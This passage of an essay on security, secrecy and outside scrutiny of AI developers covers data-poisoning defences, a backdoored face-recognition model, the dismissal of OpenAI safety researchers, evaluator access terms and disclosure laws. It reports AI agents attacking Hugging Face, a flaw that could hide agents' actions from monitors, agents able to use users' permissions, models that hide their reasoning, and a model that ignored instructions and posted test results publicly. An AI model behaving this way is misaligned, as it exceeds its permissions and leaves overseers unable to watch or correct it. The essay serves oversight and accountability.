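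Hashes can show whether data has changed since they were computed. They are especially useful for large image collections distributed as lists of web links. Some of the web addresses expire, and anyone who buys one can replace its pictures. NSA and its partners report that an attacker could gain enough control of a typical collection to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. If the list's compilers publish a hash of each original picture, anyone training on the collection can recalculate the hashes on download and discard pictures that don't match. This also discards pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing.

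A hash doesn't protect against data that was already bad when someone calculated the hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, so a vandal can edit a page just before a snapshot, which then preserves the edit even if a volunteer corrects it minutes later. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest copying the pages in a random order or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

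Digital signatures record who vouched for the data. The agencies want the original supplier to sign each dataset and anyone who revises it to sign the new version. The owner should keep the history in a signed ledger that allows additions but no undetected changes, check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails. A signature can't show that a label is correct, but investigators can use it to identify whose data to examine. Text gathered from the open web often has no one to sign it, and the agencies advise organisations not to use such data if they lack the resources to check it.

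Encryption can make poisoning harder to find, because only the contributor can look at the records. CalTrain tries to solve this with a second enclave. For every training image, the enclave stores the label, the contributor's name, a hash, and a fingerprint, which is the output of the model's second-to-last layer for that image. When the model makes a strange mistake, its user compares the fingerprint of the misjudged image with the stored ones, finds the training images that most resemble it, and asks their contributors for the originals.

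Gu and colleagues tested this on a face recognition model with a backdoor, which identified anyone as the actor A. J. Buckley if a small pattern appeared in the corner of the picture. For a picture of the director Ridley Scott with the pattern, the nine closest training images were all poisoned. For another person, three of the nine had been labelled wrongly by accident. The researchers then checked the 1,000 links listed for Buckley in the original dataset. Only about half led to pictures of him, about a quarter led to pictures of other people, and the rest no longer worked.

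The method starts only after someone notices a mistake, and it depends on contributors keeping their originals and agreeing to hand them over. A dishonest contributor could refuse. If they sent a clean picture in place of the poisoned one, the stored hash would expose the swap.

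## Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The secrecy that makes encrypted training data hard to check for sabotage also hinders outside scrutiny of AI companies. To judge whether a model is dangerous, evaluators may need a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and its training records. Regulators need to know what went wrong in an incident, and authors want to know whether a company trained on their books. Security teams have good reasons to restrict access to nearly all of this.

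*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential material under secure conditions, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. It sets out four levels of audit, from a time-limited review to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

Outside testers used to get much less access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a reliable judgement would have required the final model and the chance to train it further. According to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI later gave outside testers both early and final versions of its o3 model. In 2026, companies began to let evaluators work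 inside their offices.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

How a model reasons is a secret that matters to both competitors and safety researchers. Developers can monitor the written reasoning of models like o1, but they can also build models that pass their hidden states back through the network several times without writing out the results. Such a model can reason for longer but leaves less text to monitor. Competitors would like to copy the design if it works, and safety researchers need to know about it because it may make monitoring unreliable.

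Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers at OpenAI, wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning. They had worked on a 2025 paper that argued for this, as had senior people at several large AI companies. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that by August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had already written a similar proposal. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his draft before sharing it.

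On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but the company opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

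In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation of the three safety researchers had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had made public. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. It told The Wall Street Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

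The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for that investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

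Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. If Wang is right, the company had also failed to apply least privilege to the executive's inbox.

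Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the evidence is in private messages, some of which have probably been deleted automatically. Automatic deletion protects messages if someone later steals a phone, and Korbak calls it basic good practice. It also destroys the record an employer would need to check what an employee disclosed, so a company has a legitimate reason to insist on channels it can log. But OpenAI could have told each researcher privately, in writing, which rule they had broken and when, without publishing any secret. If it didn't, that doesn't prove retaliation, but the remaining staff have to guess which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired.

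Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The three fired researchers also urged OpenAI, in their letter to its safety bodies, to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

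### What evaluators may see

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood onto its premises for two projects. In the first, they looked for ways an AI agent could evade OpenAI's monitoring software (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). In the second, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

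Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a broader agreement that METR reached with Anthropic in October. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published fairly detailed terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Evaluators | Access | Main restrictions | Control of publication |
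|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring test at OpenAI, July–August | One each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | An escort on site; company devices that never left the building | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, July–August | Three, for six days | About 1,300 records of agents' work, with their unedited reasoning | OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes out of scope | OpenAI could redact non-public information; the evaluators stated whether anything important was missing |
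| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six, for four months | Selected models, training records and pre-approved staff | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

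The monitoring test showed why a company might want to give outsiders deep access. The evaluators found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI, and a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to use all their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. NDTV reports that three people told Reuters that OpenAI itself had not regularly checked its sandboxes for security problems, even though staff often modified them. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

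In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators depended on OpenAI to give them the right data. They originally had two days, noticed gaps in the records, and got a more complete set on their third visit. There were so many records that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they found unreliable. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. It also redacted some figures and part of one agent's name as intellectual property.

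Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the omissions they noted. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models. Readers can't measure how much these pressures mattered.

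Anthropic's terms are more generous than those in the other agreements in the table, but they exclude model architecture, which bears on the question that divided OpenAI. Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning without knowing how much of its reasoning goes unwritten because of its design. Anthropic told employees that architectures were off limits because the risk of leaks was high. METR can still test whether the written reasoning matches the model's behaviour, but it may have to rely on the company's description of the design.

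Some evaluators at Anthropic work under different terms from METR's. The company is developing three tiers of access, the lowest of which allows narrow investigations and requires Anthropic's approval before publication. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and may get more access later. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, a business owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, evaluators argue against such outside business ties.

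OpenAI's November agreements are narrower than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. METR's first assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, the company's largest, though METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. However, OpenAI says it may show assessors materials including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

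In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this objection.

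### Ways to disclose without publishing

A confidential report can contain evidence too sensitive to publish. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reviewers with such material can check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls "confirmation". This check can't show that the company included everything relevant. Sharing confidential reports also puts a second copy of the secrets in an organisation that may be easier to break into. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a METR key for using public models in 2026 and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

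On the developer's premises, evaluators can follow up an unexpected answer, choose which records to read and run their own tests, so they may notice omissions that a written report would hide. The files stay in the building, but evaluators leave with what they remember. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.1% a year, adding METR's six people to a group of 50 with access would raise the chance of including at least one willing thief only from 4.9% to 5.4%. But an evaluator who has worked inside several competing companies is a more attractive target.

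Companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. An observer may prevent a theft but can also make staff less willing to speak frankly. A ban on working at two companies would also reduce the supply of qualified evaluators. Researchers can answer some questions without seeing individual records. Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR use a privacy-preserving tool to study how people use Claude, then released only aggregate data and audited what it had shared. This protects users' conversations, but outsiders can't inspect individual exchanges to see what the aggregate data leaves out.

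A redacted summary reaches far more people than the full version, but those readers can check only the argument, not the missing evidence. An evaluator who has read the full version can tell them whether the gaps matter. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement about whether redactions removed anything important to the conclusions. Describing what is missing also helps. After an earlier report on OpenAI, METR's Sato listed the types of material removed, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an assurance checklist. Summaries can still leak secrets if the surrounding text lets a competitor guess what a gap contains, and a company can't recall a summary after publication.

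Whistleblowers can reveal that a confidential report was false or incomplete. Other methods may miss this because the company chooses the evidence. Whistleblowers' claims still need checking, since an employee may misunderstand a project or bear a grudge. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours. But Apollo must also involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with an employee not on the approved list, so the arrangement can't serve as a confidential channel for complaints.

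An employee who reports a problem may reveal more than necessary, and a thief could pretend to be a whistleblower. A company or regulator can reduce both risks by naming a small group of people with secure equipment and technical training to receive reports. The employee can first describe the problem in general terms, and the group can then ask only for the documents it needs.

### Legal duties to protect information

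American trade-secret law gives companies an incentive to keep technical details confidential. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that shows a design to an evaluator without a confidentiality agreement could therefore weaken its case against a competitor who later obtains the design. The Act also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

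The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to adequately protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how signatories can meet this duty. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and protect unreleased weights accordingly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

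California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for that security, but the state can seek penalties if a company doesn't follow its own framework.

### Legal duties to disclose

The status of the main disclosure laws in late 2026 is as follows.

| Law | What the company must disclose | Who receives it | Status |
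|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | The public | Applies to new models since August 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026; models released earlier have until August 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | As above |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training datasets | The public | In force since January 2026; challenged by xAI |
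| California SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | The public | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | State emergency services office | As above |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | The public and the state | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Evidence that it follows its own safety plan | Third-party auditors | Signed in 2026; audits from January 2028 |

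For the EU summary, companies fill in a template in which they name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected most material. They don't have to identify individual books or articles, because the summary is meant to be broad rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. Officials who receive the fuller technical documents must keep them confidential.

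AB 2013 requires similar disclosures, including where the datasets came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. It has no general exception for trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026, the judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, but did not make a final decision on its validity. xAI's concern has some basis, but a high-level description of the data reveals much less than the data itself.

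SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator who later gets the full version can check whether the stated reason was true.

The reports that SB 53 keeps confidential are harder to judge. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must report on the risks of using their models internally. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* says that an earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. The law sets no minimum requirements for the reports, and a single adviser reviews them for the state.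 Legislators also set a very high threshold for reporting incidents. Mackenzie Arnold, whom Transformer quotes, thought the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified under any of the three state laws.

New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The state's financial regulator will also be able to issue more detailed rules. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its plan but won't judge the plan itself, so a company with a weak plan could still pass.

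SB 53 protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or power to investigate. Reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR would not by themselves qualify for this protection. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

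These rules may change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A lawsuit can also lead to disclosure, because a court can order a company to hand over documents while still keeping trade secrets from the public.

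### When security becomes a pretext

Critics suspect that companies invoke security to protect their profits or silence their staff. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 that evaluators would have editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

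In 2024, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Such an agreement could suppress criticism that revealed no technical secrets. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the two researchers the company dismissed that year over alleged leaks, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

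Few outsiders have been able to compare redactions with the text underneath. METR (2026) did so for five redactions in an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. But METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

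Five redactions are a small sample, and companies can withhold evidence without redacting anything. Anthropic's next risk report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence from tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

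Companies can reply that they can't take back a leaked design but can always publish a withheld finding later. This argument is strong when the secret is a short training recipe, which a competitor could memorise and use for years. It is weaker when the delay leaves people exposed to a danger, because later publication won't undo serious damage a model does in the meantime. OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to disclose that an unreleased model had ignored instructions and posted its test results on GitHub, according to Transformer.

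The argument is a good reason to keep architectures out of public reports and to make evaluators use company devices. But it doesn't justify forbidding an evaluator to say that a redaction exists, or refusing to give a dismissed employee a written reason, since neither disclosure would give a competitor a usable design.

Architecture is the hardest case because evaluators may need the detail the company most wants to protect. A company could let one or two evaluators study the design on its premises and publish only their judgement of how much of the model's reasoning its monitors can read. Competitors could infer from a low figure that the company had got a less readable design to work, but they would still have to discover how.
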